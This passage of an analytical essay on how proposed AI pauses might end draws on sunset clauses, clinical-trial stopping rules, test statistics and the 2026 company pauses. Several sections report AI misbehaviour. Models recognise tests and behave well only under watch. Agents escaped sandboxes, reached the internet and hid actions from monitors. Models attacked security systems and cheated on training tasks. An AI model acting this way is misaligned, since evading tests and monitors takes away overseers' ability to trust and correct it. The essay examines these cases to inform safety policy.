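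The British Parliament has often debated renewals much less thoroughly. In *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (PSA Parliaments, 2016), the legal researcher Jessie Blackbourn describes how the House of Commons renewed a set of powers over terrorism suspects for five years without debate, after a committee had discussed the renewal for 32 minutes. The committee's members were unsure how many people the measures covered, because the government had published the figures only an hour and a half before they met. Ten years earlier, 13 MPs had attended the first debate on renewing control orders, an earlier form of the same powers. In 2003, when the House of Lords considered renewing the power to detain foreign suspects indefinitely, four members spoke, including the minister who proposed the renewal.

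Members who want to object often lack the information to do so. University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* quotes Baroness Neville-Jones, who said in 2009 that she could not support a change after a "short and incomplete debate" in which nobody told members about the current threat. Still, renewal votes were not always a formality. In 2010 the Lords came within eight votes of rejecting the renewal of control orders, although by convention they would not have voted on the renewal at all.

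Comparative research supports the same conclusion as these anecdotes. A paper summarised in PSA Parliaments' *Do Sunset Clauses Work* (2016) examined three British and two Australian anti-terrorism laws and concluded that sunset clauses did not enable parliaments to hold governments to account. Blackbourn and McGarrity (2016), in *The Dangers of Sunsets in National Security*, expected little from an approaching deadline for the Australian intelligence service's powers to question and detain people. They were too pessimistic about the detention power, which Australia's parliament abolished in 2020 after an official reviewer had advised it to. Kysar (2011), writing about American legislation in general, doubted that sunset clauses tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility.

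A sunset clause may help a law pass even if it rarely ends one. McGarrity, Gulati and Williams (2013), in *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws*, report the complaint that sunset clauses are the "spoonful of sugar" that gets bad legislation through parliament. Doubtful legislators accept a law because they expect it to expire, but it stays in force. Opponents of an AI pause have reason to worry that a sunset clause would win votes for a pause that then continues past its expiry date.

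American states have used sunset clauses more widely. In 1976 Colorado passed one of the first comprehensive laws under which public agencies close unless legislators renew them. Ryan Quandt, an economist who co-wrote a study of such laws, describes their history in the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. He says the first reviews probably eliminated some low-value agencies, but the remaining agencies then learned how to survive and the process became routine. By the 1990s several states had repealed their laws or replaced them with softer audits.

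The study described in the Cicero Institute's *New Research* uses state data from 1963 to 2022. On average, income per head was about 27% higher within ten years of a state adopting a sunset law. It is hard to believe that reviewing agencies had so large an effect, and the estimate shrinks when the researchers exclude poorly matched states. The study also measures economic growth rather than whether states reconsidered their agencies. Quandt more usefully advises that a deadline changes behaviour only if people believe the agency might really close.

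Anti-terrorism laws are an unusually hard test for sunset clauses. A politician who lets a power lapse will be blamed for the next attack, and few members of parliament will speak up for suspects. Politicians would also fear blame for ending an AI pause too early, but some of the richest companies in the world would be lobbying against renewal, so it is unlikely to pass in 32 minutes. An AI pause is therefore less likely than a detention power to be renewed out of habit, and more likely to lapse too early.

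### Stopping rules in clinical trials

A stopping rule leaves less of the decision to whoever is in office when a test result comes in. This makes it harder for supporters of a pause to demand a better result after a good one, or for companies to claim after a bad one that the test never mattered.

Medical researchers have worked out the statistics of stopping rules in detail. Suppose doctors compare a new drug with an old one, and the two are equally good. Patients on one drug may still do better by luck. By convention, researchers count a difference as significant if luck alone would produce one at least that large no more than 5% of the time. If they check the results once, at the end, they have a 5% chance of announcing a difference that does not exist.

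If they check five times at equal intervals, and stop as soon as they see a significant difference, that chance rises to about 14%, because each look gives luck another opportunity. (Five entirely separate trials would give 23%. The figure is lower here because each look includes the patients from the earlier ones.)

The remedy is to set stricter boundaries before the trial begins. For a trial with five looks at the data, the statistician Stuart Pocock proposed requiring, at every look, a result that would occur by chance only about 1.6% of the time. Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a rule that makes early stopping very hard. The required result would occur by chance about five times in a million at the first look and about 4% of the time at the last. Both methods keep the overall chance of a false result at 5%.

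A committee of outside experts usually applies the stopping boundaries, while the researchers running the trial do not see how the groups' results compare. In 2002 such a committee recommended stopping an American trial of hormone therapy in more than 16,000 women about three years early, because breast cancer cases had crossed a boundary set in advance and the overall harms exceeded the benefits.

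A company trying to end an AI pause could keep retaking safety tests until an unsafe model passes by luck. Suppose such a model has a 5% chance of passing each set of tests. If the company can try again with new tests after each failure, the model has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A regulator who agreed in advance to allow five attempts could make each set of tests hard enough that an unsafe model would pass only 1% of the time, which would bring the overall chance back to about 5%.

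Trials often have a futility rule too, under which researchers stop when a useful answer has become very unlikely. A pause could have a similar rule. If two years of safety research produced nothing, officials would have to choose openly between a lasting ban and accepting the risk, instead of extending the pause in the hope of a result.

A condition for ending the pause can be set in advance and still be a bad one. If nobody can meet it, the pause is open-ended, however precise the wording. If it is too easy, companies will meet it while the danger remains.

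### What a clean record of tests can prove

Suppose testers give a model *n* tests and it passes them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers can rule out any *p* that would make the record very unlikely, which by convention means a chance below 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives, for large *n*:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

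If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 100 attempts. Lowering that bound to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and lowering it to 1 in a million takes about 3 million. The bound never reaches zero, so no number of tests can prove that a model is harmless.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how much harm a failure could do. A model that answers a million questions a day could meet that standard and still give nearly a thousand bad answers. That might be tolerable if the answers were merely wrong, but not if a single failure could release a pathogen.

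The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. If a model can recognise a test, it may behave well only during tests. The results then have a common cause, so 3,000 clean tests provide little more evidence than one. Researchers have found that leading models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use.

Suppose that before testing there is an 80% chance that a model is safe, a 10% chance that it is unsafe and fails one test in 100, and a 10% chance that it is unsafe but recognises every test and passes. After 3,000 clean tests, the testers can almost rule out the second possibility. The chance of the third rises from 10% to about 11%, because the second is now so unlikely and a model that hides its faults is as likely as a safe one to produce a clean record. More tests of the same kind will not lower that chance. The testers would need different evidence,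 such as tests the model cannot tell from real use, or a way of examining its internal workings.

### Letting results set the date

Bostrom modelled a pause whose length depends on test results. In his model, developers have built a superintelligent system but do not know how dangerous it is. The chance that launching it would kill everyone starts at 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, all equally likely. As in his model of a short pause, safety work reduces the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later. Each time this work cuts the risk by another fifth, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

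By the time of the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. Under his formulas, a pass lowers the developers' estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. If the system passes again after another round of safety work, the estimate falls to about 13%. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing.

Bostrom compared this policy with the best fixed launch date for developers who start with the same uncertainty and run no tests. The policy that responds to test results did better, in some scenarios because developers launched sooner and in others because they launched at a lower risk. It could hardly do worse, since developers could always ignore the tests and keep to the fixed date. But the gain looked small in percentage terms, partly, he thought, because the tests were rare and crude. They can distinguish a terrible system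 from a passable one but not a 20% risk from a 10% one.

Tests also become less frequent when developers may need them most. While safety work cuts the risk by 70% a year, developers test about every ten weeks. Once that rate has dropped to 5% a year, they wait more than four years between tests, so a system that failed early could stay under suspicion for a long time.

The model assumes that tests show how a system really behaves, so a system that recognised the tests and behaved differently during them would undermine the whole policy. It also assumes that developers act on the results, which Bostrom regards as crucial to the value of testing. He thinks allowing a launch once a system meets a safety standard might be better in theory than an outright moratorium, but that officials could struggle to define the standard precisely enough.

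### Five questions for any pause

A pause can combine the three devices. A government could end it as soon as a model met a set condition, review progress every six months, and let the whole measure expire after two years unless legislators renewed it. The condition would allow an early end, and the expiry date would limit the damage if the condition proved impossible. Whether such a pause would really end depends on the answers to five questions:

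1. **What evidence would end it?** It has to be evidence that somebody can obtain during the pause, with the models and computing power that the rules still allow.
2. **Who judges the evidence?** A company gains from a favourable verdict, and a regulator may fear blame for one. A panel like a trial's monitoring committee has less at stake, provided that neither side can choose all its members.
3. **By when must they decide?** A deadline for the research is not enough if the finished results can then sit on an official's desk.
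4. **What happens if nobody decides?** If the pause lapses, the public bears the risk of the delay, and if it continues, the people waiting for the technology do. A government could also choose something in between, such as letting companies resume with smaller models.
5. **Who can appeal, and on what grounds?** European courts check precautionary measures only for manifest errors and abuses of power, according to the European Commission, so a company that merely disagreed with the scientists would probably lose. Appeals can still matter a great deal. The indefinite detention that four Lords discussed in 2003 ended after Britain's highest court ruled the next year that it breached human rights law.

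## How proposed AI pauses would end

People who propose pausing AI development are usually clear about what should stop but much vaguer about how development would resume. The table compares seven proposed pauses with three November 2026 proposals to slow it.

PauseAI is an international campaign group. The "hardwired pause" would control AI through its chips. Three Berkeley professors from the group that proposed this pause described it in Mint in 2026. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted an agreement that the United States and China would lead. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Plan A is the AI Futures Project's plan for a deal between the United States and China. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist.

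| Proposal | What stops | For how long | Evidence needed to resume | Who decides | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-month letter (March 2023) | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No test tied to the end date | AI companies, or governments if the companies do not act | Not stated |
| Hardwired pause (October 2026) | Production of chips that can train frontier models | A decade or more, as an estimate of how long it could hold | None in the professors' article | Policymakers | None in the professors' article |
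| Statement on Superintelligence (October 2025) | Development of superintelligence | No term | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public support | Not stated | Ban continues |
| PauseAI's proposal | Training of the most powerful general AI systems | No term | Knowledge of how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control | An international agency | Pause continues |
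| Draft US–China agreement (November 2025) | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Possibly decades | A way to proceed without catastrophic risk | A council led by the two countries | Halt continues |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Development of superintelligence | Unlimited | Methods and understanding unlike today's, as their argument implies | Member governments | Treaty continues |
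| Plan A (2026) | Frontier AI research | A couple of years | Safeguards for further development | The United States and China | If the deal collapses, both sides risk losing their chips |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a much more capable new model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first | None, unless an agency extends the wait | A federal agency | Wait ends |
| Pachocki's limits | Development beyond an agreed capability level | No term | A concrete advance in understanding and monitoring AI | AI developers, by agreement | Limit stays |
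| Altman and Brockman's limit | Superintelligence too far beyond people | No term | More confidence in safety, and greater human abilities | "Society", with no enforcer named | Limit stays |

Only Amodei's waiting period clearly ends by itself. Under most of the other proposals, the restriction stays until somebody agrees to lift it.

### Dates without tests

The 2023 letter proposed a pause of "at least six months" but set no end date. During the pause, companies and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, and any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter did not specify what would happen if the protocols were unfinished after six months. Companies could have argued that they were free to resume, and campaigners could have argued that the pause should last until the protocols were ready.

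The hardwired pause would last much longer. Governments would stop factories from making chips that can train frontier models and allow only chips for running approved ones. Some of these chips would have an approved model built permanently into their circuits. As the old chips went out of service, countries would lose the means to train a new model. Like Heninger, the professors point out that governments would have to watch only a few companies. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and delivering one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes.

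Their "decade or more" is an estimate of how long such a pause could hold, not a fixed term. The estimate depends on how quickly researchers learn to train models with less computing power. The professors write that someone violating the pause now would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to get well beyond today's frontier. Suppose the number of chips needed is 300,000. If it halved every three years, it would be about 30,000 after a decade, and inspectors could probably still find that many. If it halved every year, it would be about 300 after a decade, few enough to fit in one room.

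### Tests without dates

The one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support. This wording sets the earliest point at which governments could lift the ban, but does not require them to lift it then. The statement also does not specify who would judge whether the two conditions have been met.

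A scientific consensus looks a long way off. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from leading AI conferences, in which 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. If a broad consensus means that nine in ten researchers put the chance below 10%, about three quarters of the worried group would have to change their minds. Good safety research might persuade them, but nobody can test a superintelligence before it is built, so the evidence would have to come from theory and from weaker systems.

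Public support is a separate obstacle, since voters who fear for their jobs might oppose even a safe superintelligence. The statement also does not specify whose support would count, although the result would affect people everywhere.

PauseAI wants an international agency, similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities, to decide which large training runs can go ahead. The agency could approve runs one at a time, so the pause could end gradually. But it would have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, who know what to measure, because nobody yet knows how to measure whether a very capable AI is safe.

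The draft US–China agreement has the most detailed limits. It uses the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run as a rough measure of how capable the model will be:

- Nobody may carry out a run of more than 10²⁴ operations.
- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs need neither.

Some existing models took more operations to train than the upper limit would allow. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as many. People could keep using it, but no company could train another like it from scratch. Researchers would also have to stop work on methods that lead towards superintelligence, since better methods would let developers build more capable models within the limit.

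An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Governments could change the limits after the agreement took effect, so the council could end the halt in steps by raising them. If it needed both countries' consent, either could keep the halt in place. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to be necessary until researchers solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They prefer a halt to a licensing system partly because nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI. The council would face the same difficulty in deciding whether researchers had solved alignment.

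Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty has no expiry date, which is common in arms control; the Biological Weapons Convention, for example, has none either. Their book argues that a superintelligence would kill everyone if anybody built it "using anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding. A treaty based on that argument would lose its purpose if researchers found very different techniques and understood them well. But nobody knows how to design a test that governments could use to determine when that has happened, so by the definition used here such a pause is open-ended until somebody designs one.

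### Pausing until other rules are ready

Plan A would end its pause by letting AI development resume under new safeguards. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* describes a halt of "a couple of years" in which the United States and China build those safeguards. The AI Futures Project expects an international deal to leave time to test rules that are hard to get right, such as requiring companies to prove to outside experts that their work is safe enough.

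The AI Futures Project proposed a full pause, for the United States alone, until the government could introduce less drastic rules. One such rule would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research, with the results made public. Another would let them use an AI model in their own AI research only if it were at least nine months old. The last and most difficult option would set a maximum level of risk and have independent assessors estimate how close each company was to it.

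Officials could start drafting these rules on the first day of the pause, or before it, without waiting for a scientific breakthrough. If they failed, however, the pause would stay in force because there would be no rules to replace it.

A pause could also end because diplomacy failed. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the forecaster Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the Chinese government proves determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they can without losing the race. Their work might then be no safer than when they stopped.

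### Why Amodei prefers a waiting period

Amodei wants to slow the process by which AI models help build their successors. Under his waiting period, a company that had finished a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future frontier models for the first 60 to 90 days. UA.News reports narrow exceptions for safety and compliance work. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. (Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself.)

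Each wait would end on a known date without anyone having to prove anything. The rule and the agency's power to extend waits would remain. If the agency kept extending them, it could almost stop companies from using new models in AI research, though companies could still train new models.

Small delays add up under this rule because delaying each model also delays its use in developing the next one. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He supports the idea but wants a longer wait.

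Amodei rejects a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The first reason does not apply to a pause that binds every country. Zvi therefore wants Amodei to answer Scott Alexander's question about whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Zvi presumes that Amodei would still refuse. He also complains that Amodei has not explained why he thinks safe development is possible or how Anthropic would find out if it were not, an omission that matters because a promise to stop means little without some idea of what evidence would trigger it.

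Amodei's position on an international pause has been less settled than "infeasible and undesirable" suggests. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that his September essay listed four levels of possible cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project also disagree about how much time safety work needs. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that in September Amodei thought even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. If Amodei is right, the United States might gain enough time without China's agreement, but its lead is far too short for the slowdown Lifland thinks is necessary.

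### OpenAI's moving limits

Pachocki proposed that AI developers agree on a capability limit and not cross it until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026), he gave a successor to chain-of-thought monitors as an example of what would let developers cross the limit. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and these monitors search it for signs of misbehaviour. Other limits would follow the first, each with its own condition.

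He would measure capability partly by perplexity. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower score is better. On OpenAI's test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the model typically gave the right token a probability of e^(−0.99), or about 37%. GPT-4 scored 0.91, which corresponds to about 40%. A later model began to solve open problems in mathematics at a score of 0.76, or about 47%.

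OpenAI expects more new abilities at scores of about 0.68 to 0.70, when the probability reaches about 50%, but does not know what they will be. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) notes that this range is an extrapolation, not the proposed limit, and that Pachocki was not announcing an agreement between companies.

Small differences in perplexity seem to matter a great deal, so companies would have to measure it the same way, but they use different test data and divide text into tokens differently. Perplexity also doesn't measure what a model learns after its first and largest stage of training. Zvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. A limit based on perplexity alone would have allowed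 nearly all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges these weaknesses, so he wants other measurements too.

His limit might last a long time. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that he expects current methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse as models become better at recognising tests. He also doubts that monitoring will improve as fast as training could.

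Altman and Brockman's proposal a week later was broader. They want a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people may be unable to control something they cannot understand. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says developers could raise the limit as safety techniques improve "and as human capabilities grow", but gives no figure for it. In an X post reported by NDTV Profit, Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details would matter a lot. UA.News notes that OpenAI doesn't explain what governments would do or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

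### Safety evidence or computing caps?

Amodei's preferred law would block models that reached certain capability levels unless safety and security had improved to match. Like OpenAI's limits, it would require companies to demonstrate that their safeguards were good enough. Engineers use the term "safety case" for a structured argument that safeguards are good enough. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues that governments should not yet let the speed of AI development depend on safety cases.

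In the system Westover criticises, a company that wants to deploy a model has to persuade outside auditors that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If the auditors are unconvinced, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns. Westover objects that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe. The auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies with a lot of money at stake pressed them to say yes, and dangerous work would then continue with their approval.

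Suppose one model in five is unsafe, and auditors approve 90% of the safe models but also half of the unsafe ones. Out of 100 models, they would approve 72 safe ones and 10 unsafe ones. About 12% of the approved models would be unsafe, compared with 20% before the audit. The public might take approval to mean much more than this improvement.

Checking models before deployment also misses some dangers. Thieves could steal a company's training methods before it had deployed anything, or even built a dangerous model. A company might avoid running difficult tests, such as letting its agents attempt a cyberattack, if a bad result could force it to stop. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, even though the brakes may work less well than the driver expects.

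Westover would start with rules that don't require anyone to judge whether AI is safe. The government could forbid companies to use models less than six months old in AI research, or cap the computing power they use for it. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose a cap of 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027. They estimate that it would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year, and want governments to use that year to introduce something more durable.

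A cap set as a percentage of a company's computing power weakens as the company buys more chips. In an example Larsen and Dean give, a company uses 64% of its computing power to make models more capable. Cutting that to 15% removes about three quarters of it. If the company's total computing power doubled every year, 15% of the total would equal the old amount after about two years. One of Westover's options, by contrast, is a cap at 10% of the computing power used at the end of 2026. That limit would stay the same until somebody changed it.

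Enforcing caps also requires inspectors who can tell how the chips are being used. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they divide their computing power and that independent auditors check the reports. It argues that waiting periods require audited reports too, because a company could otherwise use a forbidden model on unmonitored chips.

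The best argument for safety cases comes from the AI Futures Project, the same organisation as Westover's article. It wrote earlier in 2026 that well-run safety cases would be better than a constant cap on computing, because a cap causes most of its delay while models are still fairly weak. The extra time would be worth more later, when models are more dangerous and can also help with safety research. Safety cases also reward companies for fixing particular problems. If a company caught a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself, auditors could require the company to withdraw the model, whereas a cap would only slow the work.

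But the project's example of a numerical safety standard would allow a high risk. Each company would have to keep its chance of permanently disempowering humanity below about 1% a month. With three companies at that limit, the total chance would reach 40% in about 17 months. The project chose the figure because it thought the United States might not be able to get the risk any lower while staying ahead of China. For comparison, it noted that American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

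Bad safety cases can also lead to too much caution. Westover accepts that auditors might delay development for too long, which could let an adversary build powerful AI first and would postpone the benefits of AI. If nobody can prove that a capable model is safe, honest auditors should reject every capable model. Westover expects commercial pressure to stop them from doing so, so the main disagreement is about how auditors would behave when the evidence is poor.

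For the next year or two, Westover seems to have the better argument. A regulator can count chips more reliably than it can judge an argument about a model's hidden intentions, and a cap applies equally to every company, whether or not the government likes it. OpenAI itself expects that interpreting safety standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". But counting chips won't help a government decide when to lift the cap. Westover wants researchers to develop a science of risk assessment in the meantime, and wants an international ban until there is a science of building powerful AI safely. Resumption would therefore still depend on evidence of safety, but the decision would come later and rest on better evidence.

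A law that imposed a cap could set a date for the first decision about what replaces it and fund the research needed to make that decision. Without those provisions, legislators would probably keep renewing the cap because nobody had prepared an alternative, which is why they renew other temporary laws.

### Would a fixed end date help?

A fixed end date reassures people who fear a permanent ban, if they believe the pause will end then. Companies could plan their next training run, and patients would know how long the pause might delay new treatments. Barnett's prediction of indefinite restrictions did not cover restrictions with a fixed and predictable end.

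Governments can easily undermine confidence that a time-limited pause would end. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years, after which a conference would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The treaty did not give the conference the option of letting it end, and in 1995 the conference extended it indefinitely. Anyone worried about a lasting AI pause would want to check what options an agreement allows when its initial term ends.

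A fixed end date can also weaken companies' incentive to do safety research. If training will resume in two years regardless, a company gains little by making its models safer sooner. Requiring companies to pass a safety test before they resume training gives them a strong reason to fund the research, as long as they think they can pass.

Leicht, in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026), calls it a "blunder" to halt AI progress and resume later in a worse position. He finds pacing more promising because a government could adjust the speed as conditions changed, although he says nobody has worked out what it would involve.

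If the United States paused alone, China would benefit whether or not the pause had an end date, because it could keep developing AI from the first day. Scher and colleagues estimate that China would take around six months to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares these companies to cyclists riding in the leader's slipstream, and puts them six to seven months behind now but 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans. A six-month American pause would therefore use up the whole lead on the first estimate and roughly half of it on the others.

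China might still sprint because it expected the pause to be short. The New Indian Express describes a model of such a race from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses while the follower rushes to overtake. The follower stops rushing if it comes to see a catastrophe as worse, but having fewer chips does not stop it. If the model is right, the United States would do better to share evidence about dangerous incidents with China than to keep the pause's end date secret.

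An agreement between the two countries would be harder to sustain if it had a known end date. The Berkeley professors in Mint think a pause could last because its members would be playing a repeated game, in which a country that cheats gains now but loses the other's cooperation later. That threat weakens as the end date approaches. Suppose a country that secretly resumes training gains as much as it would from three more years of the agreement. It then benefits from cheating once fewer than three years remain. Each government can foresee this, so each has a reason to cheat a little before the other. In theory, both would therefore cheat from the first day, although people who play such games in laboratories usually cooperate until fairly near the end.

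If the pause had no end date but a 90% chance of continuing each year, both governments could always expect nine more years of cooperation, and neither would ever gain by cheating. Ending the pause when a company passes a test would not entirely remove the incentive to cheat, because once everybody can see that a company is about to pass, the end is as predictable as a fixed date.

Countries could also obey the agreement while collecting chips and improving their plans for the day it expired. Like Bostrom, the AI Futures Project worries about the surge in AI capability that could follow. Its Plan A therefore includes "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat meant to make both sides fear a collapse. The hardwired pause would reduce the danger without such a threat, provided the old training chips had gone out of service, because countries would first have to manufacture new ones when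 the pause ended.

A fixed end date suits a short pause by one country better than a long agreement between rivals. A country that pauses alone can match the length of the pause to its lead, and it loses little by announcing the date. Rivals who pause together would do better to schedule mandatory reviews of the evidence and raise the limits on training gradually, so that neither can prepare for a single day when the limits end.

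## How AI companies' own pauses of 2026 ended or were extended

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own work in 2026, providing the first direct evidence of how AI pauses end. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks in simulated environments and earns rewards for success. Agents run code and use tools at this stage, so they can do damage before release. One pause affected pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text.

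| What stopped | Stated reason | Condition for resuming | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release | Its agents had attacked outside systems, and a coming model might be very good at hacking | Safer training environments and wider monitoring | Two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The same | Tested safeguards and more evidence of alignment | Until 28 August |
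| OpenAI: training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training had reached the internet | A confirmed repair and further attacks on its own defences | 11 days, to 1 October |
| Anthropic: hacking tests and higher-risk training environments | Its models had entered outside systems without permission during tests | New monitoring and stronger isolation | Several weeks for most training; some environments were still paused on 31 August |
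| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | It wanted better security and alignment first | A higher standard on both | At least six weeks, from November to January; Anthropic may extend it |

In every case, the company that had paused its work also judged whether it could resume. Neither company announced a date for work to restart automatically, so each pause would have continued by default.

### OpenAI's summer halt

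After the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Engineers then reviewed the research jobs one at a time and let each resume once they judged it secure. OpenAI also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued while the largest run stayed on hold.

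The public learned of the two-week halt on 18 August, apparently after it had ended. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the attack and to early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be dangerously good at hacking. The company would hold the largest run while researchers tested the safeguards on smaller runs and gathered more evidence of alignment.

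Ten days later, OpenAI restarted that run, which was for future versions of Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) attributes the restart to new safety and security requirements and presents the evidence of alignment separately. In one set of tests, researchers gave models very hard hacking tasks and checked whether the models would attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

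That is a large improvement, unless Astra recognised the tests. Neither announcement gives a score a model had to reach before the run could restart, so outsiders cannot tell what results would have led OpenAI to keep waiting.

OpenAI was more precise about how staff should stop work in future. If its monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses a lot of computing power, roughly 20% as much as the work it covers.

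### The September pause

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in a training run found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped the run and decided not to resume training that model. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI would continue the pause until it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and done more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). OpenAI published this condition during the pause, so outsiders knew in advance what was supposed to end it.

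To meet the condition, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and some succeeded. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in software and errors in how OpenAI had set up its own services, and used these to move between systems and reach the live internet. Engineers fixed the flaws and tightened the restrictions, and training resumed on 1 October.

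The published condition required OpenAI to carry out the red-teaming but did not specify what the results had to be. Afterwards, the company said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is a weaker standard than finding no route, and though it may be sensible, OpenAI was free to choose it after seeing the results.

OpenAI did not announce the resumption until 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had published several weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired every weakness affecting its production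 safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs.

### Anthropic's halted tests and environments

Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had entered real computer systems during hacking tests. It stopped outside organisations from running such tests on unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused training in higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The public learned of the training pause only when Anthropic described these changes at the end of August, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

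Anthropic restarted its own tests after moving the riskiest ones to better-isolated systems and installing a monitor that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers could resume under required practices, such as confirming before a test that the task is solvable in principle, because an agent given an impossible task often looks for a way around it. By 31 August most of the reinforcement learning had also resumed. Some environments still needed human review, and others needed an updated monitor.

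Anthropic had already taken a similar step in April, when it froze all changes to its environments for about a month. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that engineers had been adding environments faster than staff could check them for flaws, such as tasks that a model could solve only by cheating. Staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and put them back only after repairs.

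Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and set strict criteria for each team to meet before it could return. Most teams had met them by early summer, which shows that people can sometimes meet demanding conditions for resuming their work. However, Anthropic also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training too long.

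### A promise dropped, and a voluntary delay

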